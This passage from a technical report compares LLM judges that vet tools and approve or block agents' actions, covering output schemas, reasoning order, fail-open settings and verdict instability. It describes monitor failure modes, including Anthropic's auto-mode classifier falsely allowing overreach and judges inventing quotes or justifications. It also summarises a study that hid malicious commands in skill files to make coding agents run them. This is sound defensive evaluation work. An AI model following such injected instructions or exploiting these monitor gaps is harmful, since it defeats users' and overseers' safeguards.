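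That support applies to schemas with room for reasoning. Fan excludes answer-only schemas from the capacity argument because they remove reasoning instead of competing with it. With an answer-only schema, GPT-4o scored only 17% on the hard mathematics problems. The log-summary schema is also answer-only, though it should do less harm on questions that need no intermediate steps.

Suppose that log-summary passes its crash report through five functions, and that a setting in another file determines the address. The question about sending files outside the company still has three permitted answers, but the judge has to follow the data through every step. If the general claim of no effect is right, the format should cause no loss here either. But on the object-tracking task, the closest match in these studies, GPT-4.1 lost almost 13 points with a two-field schema. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points with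 a long schema on Fan's version of that task.

If Fan's account is right, the loss on such a case will depend on the model, the schema and the output limit. A capable model with one reasoning field and enough tokens should lose little. A weaker one should do worse if every verdict also needs a severity, a confidence score, a list of line numbers and a suggested repair. With 20 policy questions, those four fields would add 80 values, many of which have no bearing on whether the tool is allowed.

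JSON fields that follow the steps of a problem might improve accuracy. In a single run of 100 law questions, the JSON form raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points, which Fan attributes to fields that made it consider each option. On 100 physics questions, which required a chain of calculations, the form lowered accuracy by 13 points. A security schema could include fields for each outside connection and the data it carries, placed before the verdict field. Whether this would raise accuracy, as in law, or lower it, as in physics, is untested.

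The company can't tell which cases are hard from the number of permitted answers. The same question may take one step for a short script and 20 for a large tool, and the company normally sets the schema and output limit before it knows which tool it will receive. It can choose settings that suit the longest cases, or send those cases through a separate reasoning step before asking for the JSON.

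## Whether a judge should reason before its verdict

Reasoning before a verdict takes tokens and time, and a company may need verdicts on thousands of actions a day. The extra tokens and time are justified only if reasoning improves enough verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, factual questions and content moderation, but a comparison of five judges and the published error rates of a working product concern agents' actions.

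### Four places for the reasoning

Suppose again that log-summary passes its crash report through five functions before sending it. A judge could answer the question about sending file contents outside the company in four ways:

| Design | What the model has generated when it picks the verdict | What the company can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The opening of the JSON object | The verdict |
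| Verdict, then explanation | The opening of the JSON object | The verdict and an explanation of it |
| Explanation, then verdict, both in the JSON | The explanation | The explanation and the verdict |
| Thinking, then JSON | As much working as the token limit allows | The verdict, and the thinking if the interface returns it |

An explanation written after the verdict can't influence it, so a judge that explains afterwards bases its verdict on the same information as one that gives only a verdict. If the judge answers "no" and then describes the crash report in its explanation, the decision code will still allow the tool unless it also reads the explanation.

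Even when the explanation comes after the verdict, asking for one can affect the verdict, because the model reads the request before it answers. If the model answers several questions in one reply, its explanation of the first answer can also influence the second. For example, a mistaken account of why a network call is harmless could affect the answer about downloaded code.

A judge's explanation can be false whether it comes before or after the verdict. In *DAFE*, a study of language models that grade factual answers, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) describe a judge that rejected a correct answer and made up a historical claim to support the rejection. Explanations are still useful in a log because a reviewer can check them against the evidence, but they are not a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict.

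### What the theory rules out

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, proved a limit on what a model can work out if it may only give its answer. The theorem covers transformers, the usual design for language models, with a fixed number of layers and with numerical precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. It also assumes a grammar $G$ that permits a finite number of replies, as the log-summary schema does. For every input length $n$ there is then a circuit $\mathrm{Th}_n$ that gives the same reply as the model:

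$$\mathcal{L}_G(x) = \mathrm{Th}_n(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of length } n$$

These circuits belong to a class called TC⁰. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set threshold. A longer input may need more gates, but the number of layers stays the same, so the circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. It can take a majority vote or add up a long list of numbers.

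A model of this kind that may reply only "yes" or "no" appears unable to follow a path of unknown length. *CRANE* gives the example of a set of points joined by arrows, where the question is whether the arrows lead from one given point to another. If TC⁰ circuits could answer this for every set of points and arrows, TC⁰ would equal a class called NL, and most complexity theorists believe the two differ. If they do differ, no such model can answer correctly in every case.

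Some policy questions, such as whether log lines can reach a network call, amount to asking whether a path exists in a graph where the points are functions and the arrows are the data passed between them.

The limit disappears when the model can write out its steps. Banerjee and colleagues show that for any computation, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out by writing one token per step. The grammar only has to allow a stretch of reasoning $R$ before the answer:

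$$G_a \to R\,G$$

A JSON schema with an explanation field before the verdict has this shape, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid JSON itself. Putting the explanation after the verdict should not help, because the model still picks the verdict after a fixed number of tokens. This second claim is an inference, since the published theorem covers only finite sets of replies and a free-text field makes the set infinite.

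The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length and doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. A model with dozens of layers may be able to follow log-summary's five functions without writing out any steps. The result about reasoning shows only that a suitable model exists, so a trained model may still reason badly. The theorem doesn't affect questions that a single line of code settles. A company can also avoid the problem by tracing the path with an ordinary program, such as the code-search tool Joern, and giving the judge the result as evidence.

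Banerjee and colleagues also tested nine open-weight models on maths problems whose answers are formulas. The averages below come from their published scores.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no grammar | 27.0% |
| Answer only, grammar enforced | 28.3% |
| Reasoning, then an answer with no grammar | 31.6% |
| Reasoning, then an answer with the grammar enforced | 36.7% |

Enforcing the grammar did not hurt the models' performance on average, and they did better when they reasoned first. This agrees with the earlier finding that models recover most of their accuracy when they solve a problem before formatting the answer. The comparison probably understates the benefit of reasoning, because some models wrote more than the answer in the first condition. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 128 tokens there, while Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 23.

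### Whether models told to answer directly do so

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reason in their visible replies after being told not to. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on two sets of questions for each type of answer. GPT-5.5 checked the text around each answer for an explicit inference step, and on a sample it agreed with human readers 98.8% of the time. The table shows the share of replies that contained such a step.

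| Type of question | Thinking off or at its minimum | Same setting, plus an instruction to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open answer | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Switching thinking off therefore does not stop a model from reasoning in its ordinary reply. Researchers who compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning" need to check the replies as well as the settings, especially if the questions are open-ended.

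On yes-or-no questions, the models mostly followed the strict instruction, and accuracy stayed at about 85%. On open questions, the same instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely. This suggests that many policy questions need no written reasoning, but the study's yes-or-no questions tested reading and general knowledge, and none was about security.

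A language model can write out reasoning on difficult questions even when the answer is only "yes" or "no". Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice maths questions so that Qwen3-32B had to say whether a proposed answer was right. With thinking off, it wrote out a step of inference in 37% of its replies, compared with 87% for the multiple-choice version. A schema that didn't allow reasoning would have prevented the model from writing these steps.

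In another test, the researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Across four models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 74.7%. Missing reasoning can't explain most of this drop, because the strict instruction had already removed almost all visible reasoning without a similar loss. Scoring may explain part of it, since some boxes were empty or unclosed and only the first box counted. Interfaces that write the opening of a forced function call also start the model's reply, so a company that uses one should test whether this lowers accuracy too.

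### Whether explanations make verdicts steadier

Badshah and Sajjad report a large benefit from explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether short factual answers written by Mistral 7B matched a reference answer. It either explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict of true or false, or gave only the verdict. Without explanations, 13% of verdicts changed when the judge saw the same answers again, and agreement with human raters fell from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.72.

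Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two raters who each accept 40% of answers at random would agree on 52% of them. Chance agreement is close to that level for Mistral's answers in one of the question sets. At that level, a kappa of 0.95 means agreement on about 98% of cases, and a kappa of 0.72 means about 87%.

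This result calls for caution. The paper doesn't give the number of answers in the comparison. In its repeat test with explanations, which used 100 answers, no verdict changed in five runs. The kappa of 0.95 is also higher than the same judge's best on Mistral's answers in the main experiment, which was 0.90. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and comparing an answer with a reference takes much less work than tracing data through a program.

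The same appendix reports no significant difference between explaining first and giving the verdict first. If explanations helped by informing the verdict, the order should have mattered. The request for an explanation may alone have made the judge more careful, or one of these small tests may have given a misleading result. Either way, the 13% figure is weak evidence for reasoning before the verdict.

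### More accurate verdicts but less useful probabilities

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in content moderation. In *Reasoning's Razor*, they ran the same models with and without reasoning on safe and unsafe texts. They opened a JSON field called `classification` and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe", either immediately or after the model had reasoned. This is nearly the same as comparing a verdict-only judge with one that reasons first.

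Reasoning generally made the models more accurate. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for the task caught 76.9% of unsafe texts when it reasoned, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. A company that can't tolerate so many false alarms could block a text only when the model's probability for "Unsafe" passes a higher threshold. When the threshold was set to block no more than 1% of safe texts, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning but only 13.8% with it.

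After the model reasoned, most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even when its verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability it gave that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. This is probably because once a model has written a paragraph concluding that a text is unsafe, "Unsafe" is almost the only word that fits. The probability would then reflect how well the verdict agrees with the paragraph rather than how likely the paragraph is to be right.

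A company using the log-summary contract would get the gain in accuracy and wouldn't need the probabilities, because the contract uses only the answers. A company that uses probabilities to choose which cases go to a person might do better to record them before the model reasons. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly, and on several test sets this method caught no unsafe texts at the 1% limit.

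Reasoning may also leave a verdict unchanged. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's internal state at its first thinking token predicted whether it would refuse a request, and that later deliberation had little influence. The study measured models' own refusals, not verdicts on other systems. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five model families with thinking on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and in 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. In all five families, the ethical framework a model cited as its reason changed more often than the verdict.

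These results are consistent with the theorem in *CRANE*. Deciding whether a request is harmful may not take many steps, so written reasoning has less to add. The results are also a reason not to assume that a judge reached its verdict by reasoning just because it gave a long explanation.

### Jev, a model that returns no text

Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, is an extreme example of the verdict-only design. It receives a description of a case and a set of questions with permitted answers, and returns an answer to each question with probabilities. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Jev means structured output is interesting again* that Jev answers all the questions in one pass instead of generating a reply token by token. This means it can't spend longer on a hard case.

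Goedecke also points out that an ordinary model can do something similar if a program writes the reply up to the answer and lets the model generate one token from the permitted choices. It is hard to tell how different Jev is internally because TypeSafe, which calls it "neither small nor an LLM", has not published its architecture or training data (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026).

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compares Jev with four generative models on a security task. The judges read 5,219 saved records of agents at work and scored the risk in each from 1 to 5, with a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe behavior. In the next table, precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are averages over four collections of records and count only the cases that a judge answered.

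| Judge | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Median time | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.5% | 77.1 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 82.8% | 1.0 s | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.4% | 91.9 | 64.1 | 74.1 | 86.5% | 33.3 s | $14.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.9% | 51.6 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 61.5% | 8.3 s | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 93.3 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 92.1% | 35.9 s | $8.36 |
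| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.4% | 92.0 | 37.2 | 49.4 | 76.4% | 28.7 s | $4.89 |

Jev had the highest F1 and cost about 1/76 as much as GLM-5.2, the best generative judge. GLM-5.2 was more accurate on average because it rarely flagged safe behaviour. The times and costs exclude failed requests.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on ATBench500 show why coverage matters. It was right in 98.7% of the cases it answered, but it answered only 151 of 500. Most of the records it left unanswered were unsafe, and those are the most important ones to judge. It returned a verdict on 135 of the 250 safe records and only 16 of the 250 unsafe ones, so labeling all 151 answered records safe would have been right 89% of the time. Its yield, the share of all 500 records it judged correctly, was 29.8%.

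Jev's lead over GLM also depends on the collection:

| Collection | Records | Jev: precision / recall / F1 | GLM-5.2: precision / recall / F1 | Yield, Jev / GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 564 | 92.6 / 84.7 / 88.5 | 99.2 / 88.2 / 93.4 | 87.9% / 91.7% |
| ATBench500 | 500 | 88.9 / 99.2 / 93.8 | 96.6 / 77.3 / 85.9 | 91.8% / 74.4% |
| TraceSafe | 540 | 72.2 / 63.8 / 67.8 | 92.2 / 59.6 / 72.4 | 66.1% / 70.4% |
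| MCPHunt | 3,615 | 54.7 / 69.1 / 61.1 | 79.8 / 31.2 / 44.9 | 75.7% / 80.9% |

On the records that both judges answered, Jev's average F1 was 2.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 4.8. Without MCPHunt, GLM would have led by about a point. MCPHunt tests whether private data moves between services, so it is the closest of the four collections to the log-summary question. It was also the hardest for both judges. A program that called every MCPHunt record safe would have had a yield of 78.0%, higher than Jev's.

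A company may care more about the number of each kind of error than about F1. Across all the records with a verdict, Jev missed 379 of 1,567 unsafe ones (24%) and wrongly flagged 553 of 3,415 safe ones (16%). GLM missed 659 of 1,409 unsafe ones (47%) and wrongly flagged 75 of 3,518 safe ones (2%). More than two thirds of these records come from MCPHunt. Jev would suit a company that wants a first screen to catch more of the unsafe records, and GLM would suit one that has to justify every alarm.

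### Why the comparison does not isolate reasoning

The judges were different models with different instructions, so these results don't show that a judge doesn't need to reason. The generative judges had a long prompt with instructions to look for the strongest counterevidence, to distinguish encountering an attack from acting on it, and not to treat ordinary use of data as a leak. Jev had a few sentences of instructions for each question. The longer prompt might explain why GLM flagged so little, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same prompt and flagged far more.

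The generative judges may not have reasoned before their verdicts either. Their output contract listed the risk score before the explanation, so an explanation written in that order could not have informed the score. The paper doesn't report whether thinking was on. If it was off, the experiment compared a verdict-only judge with judges that gave a verdict and then explained it.

Wang and Gao also revised the labels for TraceSafe and MCPHunt, which together contain 80% of the records, to separate agents that resisted an attack from agents that followed one. The distinction is sensible, but they recommend that future studies use independently reviewed labels. The shared threshold may also matter. A score of 3 includes cases with conflicting evidence, and a lower threshold might have raised GLM's recall but reduced its precision somewhat.

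A test of the effect of reasoning alone would run the same model on the same prompt with thinking on and off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) comes closer by comparing a four-billion-parameter decision model with generative models of the same size. It attributes the decision model's remaining weakness in checking correctness to its lack of reasoning, not its size. When the judges had a reference answer for each question, models like Jev did about as well as judges that reasoned.

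*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar division. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 when the judge could take the verdict directly from the text, as when checking a statement against supplied evidence. It did worse on moderately hard items that reasoning models could still solve. Neither study tested verdicts on whether a tool is safe, but both suggest that a judge can do without reasoning when its input contains the deciding fact.

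### Reasoning only about flagged cases

A company can also have a judge give a short verdict on every case and reason about only some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, which approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first generates one token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is told to err on the side of blocking at this step. If it answers "yes", it reads the same material again, reasons step by step and decides whether the block should stand.

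Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, on real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to send data out:

| Type of error | Cases | Short verdict alone | With reasoning on flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denies, ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False allows, real overreach | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| False allows, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

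The reasoning removed about 95% of the false denies, but it also added false allows. This follows from the design, because the reasoning step sees only blocked actions and can only confirm a block or lift it. If the short verdict misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions, and the reasoning step wrongly releases a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the whole system misses

$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

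The published rates imply that $m_2$ is about 11% for real overreach. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the judge took that as permission to overwrite the project's history. The figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the short verdict also came with an instruction to lean towards blocking.

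Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the reasoning step would prevent about 81 false denies and add about 0.1 false allows per 1,000 actions, or roughly 780 false denies avoided for each extra false allow. In Claude Code, a false deny usually causes one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. A company protecting a production database might decide that one extra false allow is worse than 780 retries.

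Such a company could also have the judge reason about actions that the short verdict allowed with low confidence, which could correct some false allows as well as false denies. *JEV-as-a-Judge* proposes a rule of this kind, accepting confident verdicts and passing uncertain ones to a stronger judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that passing cases on was worthwhile when the first judge was strong and its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often it was right. Neither paper tested the rule on security decisions.

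### When the extra cost is justified

A company vets a tool once but may authorise its calls thousands of times. At GLM's rates in the agent comparison, judging 200 tools would cost about $3 and take about two hours, even one at a time, so there is little reason to use a verdict-only judge for vetting to save money. The company can let the model think before writing the JSON and put a short explanation field before each verdict to give reviewers something to check in the log.

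At runtime, the delay matters more than the price. If an agent makes 500 calls and waits for a verdict on each, the judge would add about five hours at GLM's average time, or about ten minutes at Jev's. Using the slow judge only for the 8.5% of actions that Anthropic's short verdict wrongly flagged would bring the total to about 35 minutes. These figures combine measurements from different systems, so the saving is only a rough estimate.

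A short verdict is probably enough when a single line of evidence can settle the question. Reasoning is easier to justify when the judge must follow data through several functions, combine several steps of a task or decide what a user has authorised. Alternatively, the company can put the effort into giving the judge better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, mainly after engineers gave the judge more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

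Sending difficult cases to a person is not always safer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review an agent's commands during a coding task and replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these dangerous commands, while the automated judge blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had many harmless prompts to get through, so the result is weak evidence about a specialist who reviews a few cases a week. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

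## Whether a valid answer is correct and repeatable

Whether or not a judge reasons first, the decision code may be unable to read its reply, the answer may be wrong, or the judge may answer differently when asked again. Wrong or inconsistent answers are harder to notice than unreadable ones because they look just like good ones.

### How often models return only JSON

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges of other models' replies. The judges decided, for example, whether a reply encouraged harm or contained malicious code. These are security judgements about text, not about tools or agents' actions.

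The prompts specified four formats: an explanation that ends with the verdict, a verdict in double brackets, a reply that includes a JSON object, and a reply that is only a JSON object. Nothing enforced these formats. Each model judged 15 replies. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably produced the brackets and included the JSON, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone. A program that searches for the JSON object can still use a reply with extra text around it, but a program that accepts only JSON rejects it. Because the test was small, a model that formatted all 15 verdicts correctly could still fail up to 18% of the time.

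Biskupski and Kleber kept the 30 models whose replies contained valid JSON at least 90% of the time, then narrowed these to 12 for a full test on 534 labelled cases. GPT-4o matched the human labels most closely, with an F1 of 0.96 when the prompt included detailed criteria and worked examples. One person wrote all the labels, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect that person's reading of the criteria. Nearly every judge did worse when it reviewed its own first verdict.

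Most of the 12 models formatted about 99% of their replies correctly, but the failures were concentrated in jailbreak cases, where someone had tried to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. On those cases, the longest prompt cut the rate of correct formatting to between 74% and 85% for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Some models refused to judge harmful content, and others answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt permitted only "similar" and "not_similar". An enforced schema would have prevented the invalid answers but not the refusals.

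Newer models are usually better at returning valid JSON, with exceptions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a judge that graded answers to cybersecurity questions returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of 486,620 calls. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a set of recruitment tasks, MiniMax-M3 returned valid JSON in only 34% of 872 replies, while the other models returned it in about 98% or more. A looser text search found exactly one verdict in every MiniMax reply, and 70% of those verdicts were right.

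Loose text searches can also misread verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because the second word contains the first, the program recorded every wrong answer as correct, and a very small model appeared to have perfect accuracy. Similarly, a program that searched for "no" in a log-summary reply would also find it in "not sure".

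### What to do when no valid answer arrives

If the judge returns nothing usable, the decision code can allow the action (failing open), deny it (failing closed) or send it to a person. Google Cloud offers the first two through a `FailOpen` setting on a guardrail that uses a language model to screen conversations for unsafe input. The setting is false by default, so an error from the model blocks the conversation. If a developer sets it to true, an error bypasses the guardrail.

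A developer who checks only `FailOpen` could be misled, because a custom policy's own `fail_open` value takes precedence. Google Cloud also skips custom policy checks on short messages unless the developer turns on another setting, and a skipped check produces no error for `FailOpen` to handle.

The developer also needs to know what counts as an error. Penserai's *llm guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway that checks software actions, includes timeouts, rate limits and JSON that fails to parse among its errors. A refusal that arrives with a success code, as Anthropic's do, might not be treated as an error under such a definition.

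In the earlier example of 200 tools, 20 had no usable answer: 5 forbidden and 15 permitted. The choice of rule changes the results as follows:

| Rule for missing answers | Forbidden tools allowed | Permitted tools denied | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 14 of 50 (28%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | 0 |
| Deny | 9 of 50 (18%) | 27 of 150 (18%) | 0 |
| Escalate | 9 of 50 (18%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | 20 |

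Some of those 20 may be valid answers of "insufficient evidence". A setting for errors would not cover them, so the output contract needs a separate rule for them.

Retrying doesn't always produce a verdict. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool calls, about 3.3% of calls to the judges still had no verdict after two retries. The failures were linked to the longest inputs, which came close to some judges' length limits.

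### How dropping missing answers inflates a score

*AgentJudgeBench* permanently excluded those calls from its results. This can skew the results because answers are more often missing for long, difficult or dangerous cases. In an extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 16 of 250 unsafe records in the Jev comparison.

The way researchers average scores can add to the problem. Biskupski and Kleber weight each category's F1 by the number of usable outputs. Suppose a judge scores 0.95 on an easy category and answers all 100 cases, but scores 0.70 on a hard category and answers only 20 of 100. The weighted average is

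$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.70}{120} \approx 0.91$$

With equal weights it would be about 0.83. The judge's failures to answer hard cases reduced how much those cases count. This probably had little effect on the study's own averages, since most of the 12 models gave usable answers almost every time.

*JudgeSense* (2026) records verdicts, refusals and malformed replies as separate outcomes, and never converts a malformed reply to the nearest permitted answer. It compares judges on the cases that all of them answered, and also reports a harsher score that includes refusals. A company testing one judge can instead report a range, with the low end treating every missing answer as wrong and the high end treating every one as right. In the 200-tool example, the range for recall is 72% to 82%, so the earlier figure of 80%, which leaves out missing answers, is near the top.

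### Valid calls to the wrong function

Verma tested how much an enforced schema improves tool calls, using requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general benchmark with known correct calls. Each model had 200 trials that required a call and 200 that required none because no available function fitted the request.

| Model | Valid calls: no schema / schema | Correct calls: no schema / schema | Correctly called nothing |
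|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% / 100% | 52.0% / 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 100% | 55.5% / 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 54.5% / 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already produced only valid calls without the schema, so adding it changed nothing, and more than 40% of those calls were wrong.

For Qwen, the schema made 31 more calls valid but only 11 more correct. If it left the other calls unchanged, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were valid without it. The malformed calls seem to have had wrong content more often, too. If the same is true of security verdicts, the extra verdicts that enforcement produces would be less accurate than the rest.

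Mistral called a function in more than half of the trials where none applied. The closest mistake for a security judge is answering "yes" or "no" when the evidence is missing, so a test set should include cases where the right answer is "insufficient evidence".

Verma excluded a fourth model because the scoring program couldn't read its calls. The program scored the model at 10.5% for making correct calls but 97.5% for correctly making none, because it counted unreadable calls as decisions not to call. A security test that counted unreadable replies as denials would likewise overstate a judge's success at denying requests.

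### Requiring a line of evidence

A schema can also require the judge to quote evidence for its answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this method on a real security question in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. A skill file gives a coding agent instructions for a type of task. The researchers had six language models describe 471 attack commands as routine setup, then placed each command in a skill file with an instruction to run it before starting work.

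Two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, received an ordinary request to build a small web app. For each of 5,629 completed runs, three small open-weight judges read the transcript and decided whether the agent had said either that it would run the command or that it had run it. The judges had to return strict JSON with a true-or-false `success` field and, for a success, at least one quoted line.

In early runs, one judge invented quotes for most of the successes it reported. A schema can require a quotation, but it can't check that the quotation appears in the transcript. The researchers wrote an ordinary program to do that. It accepts a quote if a whole line matches or if six consecutive words do. The six-word rule is there because command-line tools sometimes add text to a line. If no quote passes, the program discards the reported success and records that the judge invented a quote.

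Judges also misread refusals as compliance, quoting lines such as "I did not execute the preflight" as proof of success. A second check searches the accepted quotes for refusal phrases and changes the verdict to failure if the quotes contain only refusals and no intention to run the command.

The system then takes a majority vote. A final rule corrects missed successes by counting a run as a success if the agent clearly committed to running the command and the transcript contains no refusal. This rule changed the verdicts on 16 Gemini runs and 67 Qwen runs. The table gives the share of runs counted as successful attacks.

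| Source of the verdict | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B alone | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Majority vote with the last rule | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Estimate based on human labels | 95.5% | 70.9% |

The judges had the same prompt and output format, but a company could have concluded that Qwen Code fell for 22% of the attacks or 95%, depending on which judge it used. Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step without making clear whether it would run it, and the judges judged these responses differently. A more precise question might have reduced the disagreement.

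The human estimate is based on one author's labels for 220 runs on which the judges had disagreed. The author labelled them without seeing the judges' votes, and the majority vote matched 93.6% of the labels. The estimate also assumes that unanimous verdicts were right, but there is less evidence for that. The author checked ten unanimous Qwen verdicts and disagreed with one, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

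GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, agreed with the human labels on the disputed Qwen runs less often than the small judges' majority did. This was because the judge tended to assess what the agent eventually did instead of what the agent had said it would do.

### What a quotation check misses

Suppose an agent writes "I will not execute the preflight command as required", and a judge quotes it as "I will execute the preflight command as required". The last six words match, so the altered quote passes the first check. It contains no refusal, so it passes the second check too. Requiring an exact match would catch this change but would also reject quotes with harmless formatting differences.

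A genuine quote may also fail to support the verdict. An agent that writes "the file tells me to run the setup command" has only described the instruction. The quotation check accepts such sentences, although the rule that adds successes excludes them.

For a tool review, the main weakness of these checks is that they apply only when the judge reports a finding. The dangerous mistake with log-summary is a false "no", and the judge can't quote a line for behaviour it overlooked. A company could have an ordinary program list every network call in the source code and require the judge to explain each one. This would expose an omission, but not a wrong explanation.

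The evidence in a transcript can also be incomplete. Yang and colleagues looked separately for signs that the attack command had executed, and confirmed it in only one run. They attribute the low count mainly to a two-minute time limit and a restrictive test environment. Their success rates therefore measure what the agents said they would do rather than actual damage.

### One judge, ten runs

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when its input stays the same. Four judges compared pairs of chatbot answers and returned "A", "B" or "tie". Ayyagari kept the answers and each judge's version fixed, set the temperature to zero, and ran every comparison ten times. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one.

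The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts, averaged over all comparisons in two benchmarks.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

If $a$ of ten runs give one verdict and the rest give another, the chance that two different runs disagree is

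$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45}$$

Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, so most of its verdicts were stable. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which makes those verdicts close to arbitrary. For comparison, if ten runs split eight to two, any two of them have a 36% chance of disagreeing.

These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals, and no chatbot went from beating the reference model to losing to it. This averaging doesn't help a security judge, because each tool gets its own decision. If a judge denies a forbidden tool in eight runs out of ten, three independent attempts have a 49% chance of producing at least one "allow". The company should store the denial and apply it to repeated requests.

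Ayyagari's pilot study also shows that enforcing a format does not guarantee repeatable verdicts. When Gemini was asked for a verdict in ordinary text, about 24% of its replies could not be parsed. Many repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which Ayyagari links to the very small thinking allowance in the test. With an enforced schema that put the explanation first, parse failures fell to almost zero, but the verdicts still varied between runs.

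Ayyagari did not disable caching when comparing judges, so the service may have returned some stored replies instead of new ones. This would hide variation, perhaps more for one judge than another. The judges' task of choosing between two similar chatbot answers is also less clear-cut than many policy questions. But agreement over five runs at temperature zero was as low as 95.5% on the yes-or-no judgements in Biskupski and Kleber's study, so limiting answers to yes or no does not eliminate variation.

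### Why temperature zero does not ensure identical output

Even at temperature zero, the computer may calculate slightly different token scores each time. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

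A service processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the model's calculations. This changes the results only slightly, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The model then generates every later token from different text. In some models, other requests can also affect which parts of the network process a token. Ayyagari offers these explanations as hypotheses, since customers of a commercial service can't inspect the calculations.

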